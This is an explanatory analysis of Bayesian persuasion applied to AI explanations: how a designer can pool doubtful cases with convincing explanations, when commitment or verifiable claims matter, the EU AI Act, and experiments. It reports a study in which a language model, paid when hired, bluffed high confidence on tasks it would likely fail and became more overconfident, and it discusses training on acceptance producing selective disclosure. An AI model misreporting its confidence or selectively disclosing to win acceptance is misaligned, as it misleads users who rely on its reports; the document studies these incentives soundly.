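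Showing a naive user ten features of a home can lead to more accurate price estimates than showing all 43. This is because the algorithm has access to each home's true price, which it is not allowed to show, and picks the features that bring her estimates closest to it. A seller's algorithm could use the same method to steer her towards a higher price while showing her only true facts.

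## What the designer must be able to commit to

Once the cases arrive, a designer is tempted to show the convincing explanation in the doubtful cases that should get the weak one. The running example has 30 such cases. If the designer switched all of them and the user still trusted the explanation, acceptance would rise from 70% to 100%.

A rational user expects this. At the designer's optimum, a single switch is enough to make her reject the recommendations. With 31 doubtful cases in the group, the convincing explanation is right 79.7% of the time, and she rejects all 71 recommendations that come with it. The designer could leave some slack by pooling only 25 doubtful cases, but a promise to switch at most five more would not help, because the designer would gain as much from the sixth switch as from the first. She would expect the designer to switch every doubtful case, which would make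 the convincing explanation right only 74% of the time, so she would accept nothing.

The designer therefore needs a binding rule more than the user does. With one, the designer gets 70 more acceptances per 100 cases, while a user who gets 80% of cases right on her own still gets 80% right.

### What has to be fixed and known

The user has to know that the policy is to show the convincing explanation in every clear case and in half of the doubtful ones. She also has to be sure that nobody overrides the policy in individual cases, for instance when a large sale depends on one recommendation.

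The designer must also be unable to change the explainer (the software that produces the explanations) without telling her. Suppose an update raised the share of doubtful cases with the convincing explanation from 50% to 60%. Acceptance would rise to 76% as long as she trusted the old rule, but the explanation would be right 78.4% of the time instead of 80%. She would need about 2,700 cases with that explanation to distinguish the drop from chance at two standard errors.

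The designer must show the other 30 doubtful cases with a display that marks them as doubtful. The convincing explanation persuades a rational user only because she sometimes sees this display instead. A sales team would probably want to drop this display first, since it leads only to rejections.

Software makes part of this easy, because a fixed explainer applies the same rule to every case, without a person who might be tempted to make an exception. It is harder to show users what the rule is, or to prove that it hasn't changed since last week.

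Users may have to learn the rule from experience. *Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion* (Probine, Karabag and Topcu, 2025) studies a sender who commits to a rule that the receiver has to infer from past rounds. The paper puts an upper limit on how much the sender loses compared with facing a receiver who already knows the rule. The limit falls as the rounds accumulate and rises as the receiver's beliefs approach the point where she would change her action. The designer's best policy puts the user exactly at that point, where the limit gives no guarantee.

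Having to learn the designer's rule from past results protects the user, because the designer has to leave a margin for an unlucky run of results. The effect can be large. Suppose the user accepts only if at least 80 of the last 100 recommendations with the convincing explanation were right. If the designer pools 30 doubtful cases with the clear ones, the record meets the user's standard only about 56% of the time, so acceptance averages about 39%, slightly less than under full disclosure. Pooling 15 doubtful cases raises average acceptance to about 52%, and the user is then right in about 83% of cases.

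### The case for assuming commitment

Kamenica and Gentzkow argue that their assumption is weaker than it looks, because the prosecutor never wants to order another test after seeing the first result. If the result is "guilty", the judge is already about to convict, and if it is "innocent", no doubt remains for another test to resolve.

The sender also does not have to promise to report the result. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the outcome is the same if he can conceal it, as long as the receiver knows which test he ran and can verify whatever he does report. A designer could therefore be free to withhold explanations if the user knew how the explainer worked and the designer could not forge its output, because the user would treat a missing explanation as the weak one.

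They also list five kinds of setting in which commitment is a reasonable approximation. Each has some counterpart in AI products.

| Source of commitment | Kamenica and Gentzkow's examples | Nearest counterpart for AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duty | Prosecutors must disclose evidence that favours the accused | A duty to disclose signs that a recommendation may be wrong |
| Fixed disclosure rule | A school's coarse grades, a rating agency's hospital scores | Confidence bands such as "high" and "low" |
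| Contract or reputation | Performance reviews, tenure reviews | A contract that specifies how the explainer works |
| Public tests with checkable results | Registered clinical trials | Filing the explainer with an outside body before release |
| The receiver watches the test | Public taste tests, trial versions of software | A trial on cases whose answers the customer knows |

Confidence bands are probably the closest match. An AI product can have a precise confidence score and show only a band, just as a school knows every student's marks and publishes only letter grades. But a company can change where "high" begins in any software update. A trial period has a similar weakness, because it shows how often the convincing explanation was right during the trial but not what the explainer will do after the sale.

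Legal duties do not guarantee compliance either. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) cites a study of 4,209 clinical trials whose results were legally due in 2018 and 2019. Sponsors met the one-year deadline for only about 41% of them.

The calibration test of Jain and Perchet, discussed earlier, is another substitute for commitment. A user who repeats whatever has worked best so far may be easier to exploit. Jain and Perchet show that the expert can sometimes gain more from such a user than commitment would bring.

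### Cheap talk and verifiable claims

Economists call a message *cheap talk* if the sender can say anything without penalty and the receiver cannot check it. A chatbot's remark that it is "very confident" comes close. Under *verifiable disclosure*, the sender may stay silent or be vague, but any claim must be true and the receiver must be able to check it. A coding assistant makes this kind of claim when it shows a test the programmer can rerun.

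With cheap talk, the user in the running example rejects every recommendation. If one explanation led to more acceptance than another, the designer would use it in every case, so all the explanations in use must lead to the same acceptance rate. Since the AI is right 74% of the time overall, there must be at least one explanation for which it is right no more than 74% of the time. The user rejects recommendations that come with that explanation, so the acceptance rate must be zero for the others too.

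With verifiable claims, the designer can at least prove that the clear cases are clear. The user accepts those 40, as she would under full disclosure. The designer could try to get some doubtful cases accepted with a vaguer claim, such as "this case is either clear or doubtful", which is always true. But if the user ever accepted cases on that claim, the designer would make it in all 60 doubtful cases. Even if the designer also made it in the 40 clear cases, the AI would be right only 74% of the time. So the user rejects cases presented this way, and acceptance stays at 40%.

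### Rules with occasional overrides

Real commitment may lie between cheap talk and a rule that nobody can break. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) models a sender who publicly announces a reporting rule. The institution that issues the reports follows the rule with probability *x*. Otherwise, the sender secretly picks the message. The receiver knows *x* but cannot tell which messages the sender picked. The model is Bayesian persuasion when *x* is 1 and cheap talk when *x* is 0.

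In the running example, a designer who overrides the rule always picks the convincing explanation. Overrides therefore put it on 60(1 − x) of the 60 doubtful cases. If the rule itself assigns it to a share *q* of the doubtful cases, that adds another 60xq. The user accepts as long as the total is no more than 30:

60(1 − x) + 60xq ≤ 30

Rearranging gives q ≤ 1 − 1/(2x). This upper limit is 1/2 when *x* is 1, as before, and falls to zero when *x* is 0.5. When *x* is below 0.5, overrides alone put the convincing explanation on too many doubtful cases, and no rule can make up for them.

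| How often the designer follows the rule | Doubtful cases pooled by the rule | Doubtful cases pooled by overrides | Convincing explanation right | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30 | 0 | 80% | 70% |
| 90% | 24 | 6 | 80% | 70% |
| 75% | 15 | 15 | 80% | 70% |
| 50% | 0 | 30 | 80% | 70% |
| 49% | 0 | 30.6 | 79.8% | 0 |
| 40% | 0 | 36 | 78.4% | 0 |

The designer makes up for weaker commitment by announcing a more candid rule. When *x* is 0.5, the official rule is full disclosure, and all the pooling comes from overrides. An auditor who read only the rule would find no problem. If the designer failed to adjust, so that the rule still pooled half of the doubtful cases while overrides affected one case in ten, the convincing explanation would be right 79.2% of the time, and the user would reject it.

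In general, *x* must be at least 1 − q*, where q* is the share of doubtful cases that a fully committed designer can pool. The prosecutor must follow his rule at least four times in seven. For a user with a threshold of 0.90, who tolerates few doubtful cases, the designer must follow the rule at least eight times in nine.

Lipnowski and colleagues call the sudden drop a *collapse of trust*. They prove that whenever commitment benefits the sender, a collapse occurs for some prior belief and some level of *x*. They also prove that it occurs at full commitment only in exceptional cases, so a very small risk of overrides usually does the sender little harm.

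Weaker commitment can help a receiver with more than two options, though it does not help the user in the running example, who is right 80% of the time at every level of *x*. In Lipnowski and colleagues' main example, a head of state wants a firm to invest, and the central bank reports on the economy, which is equally likely to be good or bad. A large investment earns the firm 1 in a good economy and loses it 1 in a bad one, while a small investment earns 3/4 or loses 1/4. With full commitment, the bank's best report leads the firm to make a large investment half the time and a small one otherwise. The firm's average profit is 1/4, the same as with no report.

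If the bank follows its rule only two thirds of the time, that report no longer persuades the firm to invest heavily, so the leader does best by ordering a report that reveals everything. The firm then invests heavily two thirds of the time and not at all otherwise, and its average profit rises to 1/3. If the bank's independence falls any further, no report can persuade the firm to invest heavily, and its profit drops back to 1/4. Something similar could happen with AI advice if a programmer can merge a suggestion, test it first or reject it. A less credible designer might then have to admit outright that some suggestions are bad.

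### When provable claims can replace commitment

Verifiable claims can do as well as commitment when confidence varies continuously, although with only two levels they did no better for the designer than full disclosure. In the earlier example, confidence is equally likely to fall anywhere between 50% and 100%, and the user's threshold is 85%. Suppose the designer cannot commit to anything but can prove true statements about the AI's confidence, and the user expects to see "confidence is at least 70%" whenever that is true. Confidence in those cases averages 85%, so she accepts.

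The designer cannot improve on this. When confidence is 0.69, the designer cannot prove the same statement. If the designer made a weaker one, such as "at least 60%", the user would not expect it, so she would assume the lowest confidence it allows and reject the recommendation. When confidence is 0.95, the designer could prove more, but the user already accepts. The acceptance rate is 60%, the same as a committed designer would get.

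Titova and Zhang (2025) prove in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* that this works in general when the receiver has two actions and the state lies on a continuous scale where no single value has positive probability. They contrast it with older models of disclosure in which the sender ends up revealing everything. In those models a buyer can always buy slightly more of a slightly better product, so every seller gains by proving that his product is better than the ones just below it. When the buyer chooses only whether to buy, a seller whose product is already good enough gains nothing by proving that it is even better.

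Their exact condition has two parts. Some policy that is best under commitment must lead to only one action in each state, and the sender must never do worse under it than by revealing the state. The prosecutor's best investigation fails the first part because it leads to conviction for some innocent defendants and acquittal for others. A prosecutor who knew that a defendant was innocent and could choose between the two messages would always choose the one that leads to conviction. The designer's best policy in the running example also fails the first part, because it treats identical doubtful cases differently.

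| | Two confidence levels, threshold 0.80 | Confidence spread from 0.5 to 1, threshold 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap talk | 0 | 0 |
| Verifiable claims | 40% | Between 30% and 60% |
| Commitment | 70% | 60% |

The table gives a range because the result depends on what the user expects. Titova and Zhang point out that there is also an equilibrium in which the sender reveals everything, because the receiver assumes the worst of any vaguer statement. A user who assumes the worst would treat "at least 70%" as 70% and reject it. The designer could then persuade her only by proving that confidence was at least 85%, which is possible only in the clear cases, so acceptance would be 30%. She would be right 87.25% of the time instead of 85%. Verifiable claims therefore leave her some bargaining power that she lacks against a committed designer.

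Confidence can come in many separate levels instead of varying continuously. Titova and Zhang show that, with two actions, the sender then loses less than the share of cases at the cut-off level. If no level of confidence accounted for more than 2% of cases, the designer would lose less than two percentage points of acceptance.

Even two levels are enough if each case also carries an irrelevant label that the designer cannot choose. Suppose every case gets a serial number before the AI looks at it, and half of the doubtful cases have odd numbers. The designer could then prove the statement "this case is either clear or odd-numbered and doubtful". It is true of 40 clear cases and 30 doubtful ones, so a rational user accepts all 70. The designer cannot make this statement about an even-numbered doubtful case. The serial number replaces the random draw, though few designers would want to show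 users such a statement. Titova and Zhang prove that labels of this kind let the sender achieve the commitment outcome whenever the receiver has two actions.

The second part of the condition matters when there is a mix of users. The earlier policy for lenient and strict users gave the surest cases, from 0.975 to 1, a lower grade that only lenient users accept. That policy needs commitment, because in a case at 0.98 the designer would rather prove the figure and persuade everyone. Another policy gets the same 45% acceptance without needing commitment. Its upper grade covers confidence from 0.90 to 1 and from 0.775 to 0.825, which averages 0.90. Its lower grade covers 0.70 to 0.775 and 0.825 to 0.90, which averages 0.80. Every case that could persuade strict users on its own is in the upper grade, so the designer has nothing to gain by proving more.

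All of this requires someone who can check the claim. A user cannot tell from a single right or wrong answer whether the AI's confidence was 0.70 or 0.65. The user would have to rely on an auditor with access to the raw confidence, as in the test for pooling, and trust that the designer had not tampered with it.

### Hidden tests

A designer may also have to find out how good a recommendation is, and can then choose which findings to show. A coding assistant might run several tests on a suggestion and show only one that the suggestion passed. The programmer can rerun that test, but she does not know how many others the suggestion failed.

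Arieli and Stewart (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, study a sender who designs and runs tests in private and discloses whichever results she likes. They prove that she can still get the full payoff she would get with commitment if two conditions hold. She must always be able to run a test, and the receiver must have some reasonable response that the sender does not prefer, in any state, to the actions he takes under the commitment solution. For a designer who only wants acceptance, rejection always meets the second condition.

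In the running example, suppose that clear suggestions always pass a test and doubtful ones pass with probability *r*. If the assistant could run only one test, the designer would set *r* to 0.5. Suppose instead that it runs one test or two, with equal probability, and shows a pass if there is one. A doubtful suggestion then gets a pass with probability *r* half the time and 1 − (1 − *r*)² the other half. To keep the average at 0.5, the designer must use a harder test, with *r* at about 0.38. Someone who thought the assistant had run only one test would put the chance that a suggestion with a pass is right at 82%. The programmer allows for a discarded failure and puts it at 80%, and acceptance is again 70%.

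The condition that at least one test is always possible is strict here. Arieli and Stewart prove that when the sender cares only about the receiver's action, the chance of having no test must not exceed a limit. This limit is the lowest probability, across states, that the commitment solution leads to the sender's least preferred action. In the running example it is zero, because the best policy never leads the user to reject a clear case. But a small chance of having no test causes only a small loss. If no test were possible in 5% of cases, the user would reject those cases, and acceptance would be 66.5%.

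In Dai and colleagues' model, the sender first commits to one public test and may then run more in secret. If the receiver knows how many more tests the sender can run, secrecy does no harm, because the sender can run that many uninformative tests and show all the results, which proves that none are missing. Secrecy becomes a problem when the receiver doesn't know the number and the sender would benefit from running more tests.

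In an example from Dai and colleagues, the receiver has three actions, worth 0, 2 and 3 to the sender. With AI advice, these could be a programmer rejecting a suggestion, trying it out in a safe environment or merging it straight away. If an explanation leaves her only just willing to try the suggestion out, the designer has an incentive to run a conclusive test in secret and report the result only if it is good. A good report would lead her to merge the suggestion, and without one she would still try it out. Once she expects secret testing, she takes the lack of a report as a sign of a bad result, and the original explanation no longer persuades her. Dai and colleagues prove that if she is unsure enough about the number of hidden tests, the designer gets less than the commitment payoff in every equilibrium.

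This problem does not arise when the user can only accept or reject. The user already accepts after the convincing explanation, and after the weak one the designer has no good news to find. Dai and colleagues observe the same about the prosecutor, who can get his 60% conviction rate in some equilibrium whatever the judge believes about hidden investigations. Another equilibrium is worse for the sender. If the number of secret tests has no upper bound, the receiver can suspect that there is always another, and then only full disclosure satisfies her.

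The two papers' results seem to conflict for the programmer with three options, since the theorem in Arieli and Stewart covers her case too, but the papers define equilibrium differently. The main theorem in Arieli and Stewart uses a weaker definition, under which a receiver may disbelieve conclusive proof she did not expect to see, so the designer has no reason to look for any. Under the definition in Dai and colleagues, the receiver must believe such proof, which seems more realistic. Arieli and Stewart also consider a stricter definition, under which their result still holds for a user who can only accept or reject.

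### Rewarding the AI for full disclosure

Whoever trains an AI system decides what to reward, so the trainer could penalise the system heavily whenever it fails to reveal how sure it is. That seems an easy way to stop it from choosing which parts of the truth to share. Making its reports true would be harder, and Bayesian persuasion doesn't help with that because it assumes that the sender cannot lie.

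The proposal works if the trainer wants the user to be fully informed. A hospital that built its own adviser could train it to minimise the Brier score, which is lower under full disclosure than under the designer's best policy. But here the designer trains the adviser and gains from acceptance. Because the designer controls the reward, it can train the adviser to pool cases as easily as to disclose fully. A customer could insist on a particular reward, but she would then have to check that the company had used it, which is the same commitment problem.

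The point about truth does matter for a company that rewards only acceptance. Users' trust takes time to adjust, and until it does, users accept each doubtful case that comes with the convincing explanation. Training on short-run acceptance would therefore tend to produce a system that shows the convincing explanation in every case, and acceptance would collapse once users noticed. To reach the designer's best policy, the company would have to include users' eventual reaction in the reward.

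### What the EU AI Act requires

A law could give users what a designer's promise does not. The most relevant provision in the EU's AI Act is Article 13, which covers high-risk AI systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, these systems must be transparent enough for *deployers* to understand their output and use it appropriately. A deployer is whoever uses the system under their own authority, such as a hospital. The system must also come with instructions, which the text in RGPD's *Article 13* requires to be "concise, complete, correct and clear". According to the appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, explainability techniques can supply some of the information required in the instructions.

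These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services now have until 2 December 2027, and systems built into products already covered by EU safety law have until 2 August 2028. The National Law Review lists medical devices among these products, so an adviser that recommends biopsies would probably have the later date. An ordinary coding assistant would probably fall into neither group.

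Older systems may be exempt for longer. Another law firm, Cobalt, notes in *Digital Omnibus on AI* that the duties will cover high-risk systems already on the market only if their design changes substantially after the relevant date, and that the regulation does not define "substantially". It is therefore unclear whether a new explainer would count as a substantial change.

Article 13 does not clearly bar pooling, since its main requirements do not oblige a system to show its confidence in each case. A hospital could interpret a pooled "80%" correctly, because the AI is right in 80% of the cases given that figure. A regulator could reply that doctors cannot use the output appropriately if they cannot tell the clear cases from the doubtful ones. The article requires only an "appropriate type and degree of transparency", which could support either reading.

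The instructions could even help a designer who wants to pool. If they described the explanation policy accurately, and the law punished false descriptions, users would know the policy and could trust the designer to follow it. In the running example, acceptance would rise from zero to 70%, but users would be right no more often than before. To protect users from pooling, a law would have to apply to each case, as the duty on prosecutors does, and require the display to mark every doubtful case as doubtful.

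## Experiments that vary how much a sender pools

For a rational user and a committed designer, acceptance should rise with the share of doubtful cases pooled, up to q*, and then fall to zero. An experimenter can test this by setting how much a sender pools and counting how often receivers accept.

### A pooling trial in a trading game

The closest test is a persuasion game from *GLEE* (Shapira, Madmon and colleagues, 2024), which presents a set of economic games for language models and people to play. In each round, a seller offers a new product at a fixed price. The seller knows the product's quality, while the buyer has only a rough expectation of it. The seller sends a message, and the buyer decides whether to buy. The seller gains from every sale, just as the designer gains from every acceptance, and a recommendation to buy corresponds to the convincing explanation.

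In August 2026, teams entered AI agents in a competition to play these games live against other agents and people. Galat and Rizoiu (2026), in *How Far Can an Agent Push?*, used the competition to run a randomised trial. Four of their agents, playing as sellers, recommended every high-quality product and a fixed share of the low-quality ones. A random rule set that share, or dose, at 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% before each 20-round game. They registered their main tests before seeing any results for these sellers. They assigned 7,391 games and based the main results on the 6,425 in which the seller sent a bare signal or used standard wording.

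They also worked out when a rational buyer would follow the recommendations. Suppose that a share *p* of products are high quality and worth *v* to the buyer, that the rest are worth nothing, and that the price is *c*. The highest dose at which she should still buy is

q* = min(1, (p / (1 − p)) × (v/c − 1))

This is the earlier formula for q* in different notation. The seller is certain about every product, so h = 1 and l = 0. The buyer breaks even when the chance of high quality times *v* equals the price, so t = c/v. Putting these values and a = p into a(h − t) / ((1 − a)(t − l)) gives the same expression.

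Galat and Rizoiu use *s* for the quantity before the cap is applied. A rational buyer should buy even when the seller recommends everything if *s* is at least 1, and should ignore such a seller if *s* is below 1.

| Type of game | Rational response to a seller who recommends everything | Change in sales compared with an honest seller |
|---|---|---|
| Value known, *s* at least 1 | Buy every product | +0.194 |
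| Value known, *s* below 1 | Buy nothing | −0.067 |
| Value hidden from the seller | Depends on the hidden value | A smaller increase |

In games where following the recommendations was rational, full pooling raised the share of rounds that ended in a sale from 61.3% to 80.7%. A rational buyer would buy only the high-quality products from an honest seller but every product from a pooling one, so the predicted gain equals the share of products that are low quality. The actual gain was 52% of the predicted gain.

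Both main results go in the direction the theory predicts, but their sizes don't match it. Actual buyers bought only slightly less where rational buyers would have stopped buying. In these same games, the theory predicts that sales should rise with the dose until it reaches q*, but sales generally fell as the dose rose. The average covers games with different values of q*, which would blur any peak, but it doesn't support the idea that a seller can gain by pooling just the right share.

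The gain of 0.194 comes from games in which the buyer, like the earlier user with a threshold of 0.70, should buy everything even with no information. So in these games, pooling raises sales only by withholding information.

### Why buyers pulled back

The sellers in this trial made no commitment about how they would recommend products. Buyers did not know the dose and had to judge the seller by how earlier products had turned out. When a seller recommended everything, buyers bought 78% of the time in round 1 and 46% by round 6, the same as for an honest seller. These rates must combine all types of game, because purchases averaged 81% over all 20 rounds in the games where buying everything was rational.

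The design of another agent in the competition shows how a buyer could stop so quickly. Srivastava and Aglan (2026), in *Beating the Pool, Not the Game*, describe an agent that, in many games, stopped buying after one bad purchase unless buying blind was profitable. That would be an overreaction to a seller known to be following the best policy, since that policy leads to some bad purchases, but it is more reasonable towards a seller who can say anything.

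Sellers adapted to buyers who kept track. Arnold (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE*, started with an agent that recommended low-quality products at the rate q*. When such a buyer discovered a single bluff, it bought less for the rest of the game, and the agent lost more than the bluff had gained. Arnold then limited bluffing in the opening rounds. Srivastava and Aglan's seller was also more honest early on, and pooled freely once too few rounds were left for the buyer to punish it.

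A designer who hasn't committed to a policy has a reason to save pooling for later. An AI product, for example, could be candid during a customer's trial period and pool more afterwards. Commitment removes that reason, because users already know the policy. Galat and Rizoiu's usual selling policy already moved to full pooling late in games where buying everything was rational. They ran an eight-hour comparison between that policy and a new one that pooled from the start in those games, and found no gain in them. Full pooling therefore beat constant honesty by much more than it beat a seller who built up trust first.

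Buyers also seem to have needed more than a small expected gain before they would buy. In three comparisons made after the main trial, pooling reduced sales when *s* was between 1 and 2 and increased them when *s* was above 2. If half the products are high quality, an *s* of 1 corresponds to a threshold of 0.50 and an *s* of 2 to a threshold of 0.33. So buyers with thresholds between 0.33 and 0.50 tended to hold back, even though a 50% chance of high quality should have been enough for them. The comparisons were not randomised or planned in advance, so they are weaker evidence than the main results. They fit the earlier point that a designer who is unsure of users' thresholds or beliefs should leave a margin.

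### Whether the wording mattered

In games that allowed text, Galat and Rizoiu also randomised how the seller phrased the message. A plain "Yes." or "No." sold about as well as their standard wording, with a difference of −0.001. More rhetorical messages sold less, by 0.044, though the confidence interval just included zero. This comparison was exploratory, but the results fit the view that phrasing should not influence a buyer unless it carries evidence about the product.

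Arnold's data seem to suggest otherwise, but they are weaker evidence than the randomised comparison. Buyers bought after 66% of messages that appealed mainly to loyalty and only 31% of those that appealed to care, but half of the messages about care honestly advised the buyer to pass. Among messages that recommended buying, the gap was about 19 percentage points. Even this may not be an effect of the wording, because the agent chose its appeals according to what had worked before. The randomised comparison tested only a few styles, however, and none of them gave the buyer a reason she could check.

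The buyers in these games included both people and AI agents, and the results average over the two. This average may describe neither group well, because Shapira and colleagues found that people's results were more extreme than those of language models. Depending on the game and the role, people did either better than every model or worse than all of them.

### Giving senders real commitment

Laboratory experiments can include the commitment that the competition lacked. In *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2022), pairs of people played a game much like the prosecutor's. The details here are from the 2019 working paper, which covers 384 students. A computer draws a ball from an urn with one red ball and two blue ones. The receiver earns $2 for guessing its colour correctly, and the sender earns $2 whenever the receiver guesses red. Here a = 1/3 and t =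 1/2, so q* is 1/2, and the sender does best by saying "red" whenever the ball is red and half the time when it is blue.

The sender first chooses a rule for what to say about each colour of ball, and the receiver sees the rule. The computer follows the rule with a probability of 20%, 80% or 100%, depending on the group. Otherwise it sends a message that the sender chose after seeing the ball. In half of the groups, the sender can name either colour. In the other half, messages are verifiable, so the sender can only name the true colour or decline to name one.

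Fréchette and colleagues used the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess a rational receiver would make to measure how much information a sender gave. A correlation of 0 means no useful information, and 1 means full disclosure.

| Chance that the rule applies | Unverifiable: predicted | Unverifiable: observed | Verifiable: predicted | Verifiable: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0.00 | 1 | 0.90 |
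| 80% | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

Commitment led senders to reveal more information when they could say anything and less when they could not lie, as the theory predicts. A sender who can lie needs commitment to be believed. One who cannot lie and has little commitment ends up revealing everything, because she names the colour whenever the ball is red and the receiver takes silence to mean blue. Commitment lets her promise to stay silent about some red balls, which makes her silence persuasive.

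The students also gave in to the temptation to depart from their announced rules, which is why commitment is necessary. When messages were unverifiable and the rule applied 80% of the time, the rules they announced scored 0.43 for information, while the messages they chose after seeing the ball scored 0.02.

With full commitment, verifiable and unverifiable messages should have been equally informative, but the verifiable ones conveyed more than twice as much. Fréchette and colleagues attribute much of the gap to *commitment blind* senders, who acted as though they had no commitment even when they did. Such a sender says "red" every time if she can lie and reveals everything if she can't. Requiring claims to be checkable may therefore protect receivers more than the theory implies, at least while senders are inexperienced. A company that tests its explanations on thousands of users would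 probably learn to use its commitment better than a student does in 25 rounds.

Receivers responded to the announced rule when it always applied (full commitment) and largely ignored it when it applied only 20% of the time. Even with full commitment, guesses of red rose gradually as the evidence strengthened, without a jump at one half. Most receivers switched at some threshold, but the threshold differed from person to person. As the earlier calculation with many thresholds showed, such a spread can remove most of the gain from pooling.

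### Choosing vague words over numbers

A sender can also pool by choosing a vaguer message. "Probable" can describe a chance of 57% or 75%, so a listener cannot tell the two apart. In *Numbers Tell, Words Sell*, Thaler, Toma and Wang (2025) tested whether people choose such words more often when they want to persuade.

In the first experiment, 500 senders learned the chance of drawing a red ball from a box and had to tell a receiver about it. Some were paid for helping the receiver estimate it accurately, and others for pushing her estimate either up or down. Half of the senders chose between a number and a word from a list. Those paid for accuracy chose the word 14% of the time, compared with 35 to 40% for those paid to push the estimate one way. The other half chose between a number and a range ten points wide, and the incentive to persuade had a similar effect. Since a range is still numerical,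 this suggests that senders paid to persuade were drawn to imprecision rather than to words in particular.

The result also held for experts. Thaler and colleagues asked 145 researchers to describe the effects of real policies to government officials. Those with a reason to make the effects seem large preferred words 41% of the time, compared with 13% for the others.

The senders distorted the truth as well as hiding detail. In the first experiment, when they had a reason to persuade, about half of the words they chose were too high or too low by more than three points in the direction that paid them, compared with about a quarter of the numbers. Thaler and colleagues think that vague words give people an excuse, since someone who says "probable" of a 57% chance has not clearly lied. The sender in Bayesian persuasion has no aversion to lying, but such an aversion could push the people who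 design AI displays towards vague labels, even where a rational user would respond to a vague label and a number in the same way.

When senders had a reason to persuade, receivers' estimates were off by 13 points on average when they were given a number and 26 when they were given a word. Half of the receivers knew what their sender was paid for, but they made little or no allowance for it. They would have done better to shift their estimates against the sender's interest by about 6 points after a number and 16 after a word. These receivers were closer to the naive judge than to the rational one, so a sender would have had little reason to stop at q*.

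### When the sender is an AI

In the experiments so far, a person or a fixed program decided what to send. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) gave that decision to a language model. In the game, a user can complete a task herself, which takes effort but always works, or pay an AI agent that may fail. Only the agent knows whether its chance of success is high or low, and it reports one or the other. It earns a fee whenever the user hires it. Again, the chance of success she requires before hiring it depends on her payoffs.

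The agent cannot commit to a rule, but it has a reputation to protect. Even so, Arghal and colleagues prove that consistent honesty is not an equilibrium in a two-round game. If the user believed every report, she would blame a failure on bad luck, so bluffing would not harm the agent's reputation.

They then told a language model its true chance of success on each task and let it choose what confidence to report. The model reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail and 98% of those it would probably complete. It bluffed 72% of the time in situations where the theory predicts that an agent will always bluff. It seems to have bluffed less than predicted because it underestimated how likely the user was to accept a report of high confidence. Its average estimate was 68%, but she was certain to accept. A model that judged its users more accurately might therefore bluff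 more.

In another test, the model answered real multiple-choice mathematics questions and had to estimate its own chance of being right.

| | Asked directly | In the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence minus accuracy | 0.096 | 0.192 |
| Average confidence in right answers minus that in wrong ones | 0.285 | 0.139 |
| Accuracy when confidence was 0.90 or more | 86.8% | 74.0% |

The incentive doubled the model's overconfidence and halved the difference in confidence between its right and wrong answers. The last row shows doubtful answers moving into the group with the highest confidence. Accuracy in that group fell by almost 13 points, but the model reported about the same confidence for it. The model would therefore fail a calibration test that the designer's best policy would pass.

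Arghal and colleagues also calculated that a user who took the reports at face value would lose 68% of the benefit she could get from an honest agent. Even if she knew exactly how often the model bluffed, she would still lose about 48%, because the reports no longer contain the information she needs. These losses are calculations for a simulated user, and nobody has observed real people making these choices. The prompt also described the fee, so the experiment does not show that a model would act this way when its instructions mention no such reward.

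### From bare messages to explanations

In all these experiments, receivers got a recommendation, a colour, a word or a confidence report, without reasons. An explanation can give the user something to examine, such as a highlighted patch on a scan. If a doctor looks at the patch and notices that the case is doubtful, pooling will work less well than it does with messages that give no reasons. Pooling could also work better with explanations, if people find reasons convincing whether or not they are evidence. Experiments without explanations cannot show which of these happens.

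These experiments raise a question about how far the limit at q* protects users. In the trading game, buyers cut back far less than the theory predicts when sellers pooled beyond that limit, and Thaler and colleagues' receivers barely allowed for incentives they knew about. If users of AI advice behave similarly, a designer who pools too much may lose few acceptances, and users can end up worse off than with no AI. A direct test would randomise the share of doubtful cases that get the convincing explanation, tell some users the rule, and record everyone's own answers before they see the advice.

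A related design varies whether the AI gives advice at all. If an AI withholds advice in doubtful cases, a rational user should put more trust in the advice it does give. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) tested whether withholding some advice raised confidence in the AI's recommendations more among experts than among other users, and did not find enough evidence that it did.

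Researchers may also be able to look for persuasion without running an experiment. *Revealed Bayesian Persuasion* (Mensch, 2025) gives conditions under which a person's choices are consistent with persuasion by an unobserved sender. Checking them requires knowing the person's preferences and how their choices varied with the facts. For AI advice, researchers would need to know which recommendations users accepted, how likely each was to be right and how much mistakes harmed them. In the running example, persuasion would be suggested if users accepted every clear case, but the advice they accepted was right only just often enough to be worth taking.

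## Experiments on how people respond to AI explanations

Unlike the messages in the trading game, explanations of AI advice usually give reasons. Experiments suggest that reasons can persuade real users even when those reasons provide no evidence about whether the advice is right.

### Medical students and fluent reasoning

Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, gave 257 medical students in Wuhan 15 cases each and asked which of five drugs was right for the patient. The students spread 100 percentage points over the drugs according to how likely they thought each was to be right, then saw advice from GPT-4o, an older language model, and spread the points again. They earned more the closer their probabilities were to the right answer. GPT-4o was right on 73.4% of the 817 exam questions from which the cases came. The students got 61.7%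 right on their own on a set of warm-up questions.

Half of the students saw only the recommendation, and the other half also saw a paragraph of reasoning. One patient was a 68-year-old man with a previous heart attack and very high triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood. The explanation compared his test results with the recommended levels and described atorvastatin, the AI's first choice, as a first-line drug with proven benefit.

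| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Probability given to the right drug when the AI was right | 87.4% | 93.7% |
| Probability given to the right drug when the AI was wrong | 14.3% | 9.4% |
| Implied accuracy when the AI was right | 83.9% | 88.2% |
| Implied accuracy when the AI was wrong | 75.8% | 79.2% |

Explanations raised the probability that students assigned to the correct drug by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when the AI was wrong. Because the AI was usually right, explanations raised the probability by 3.3 points on average.

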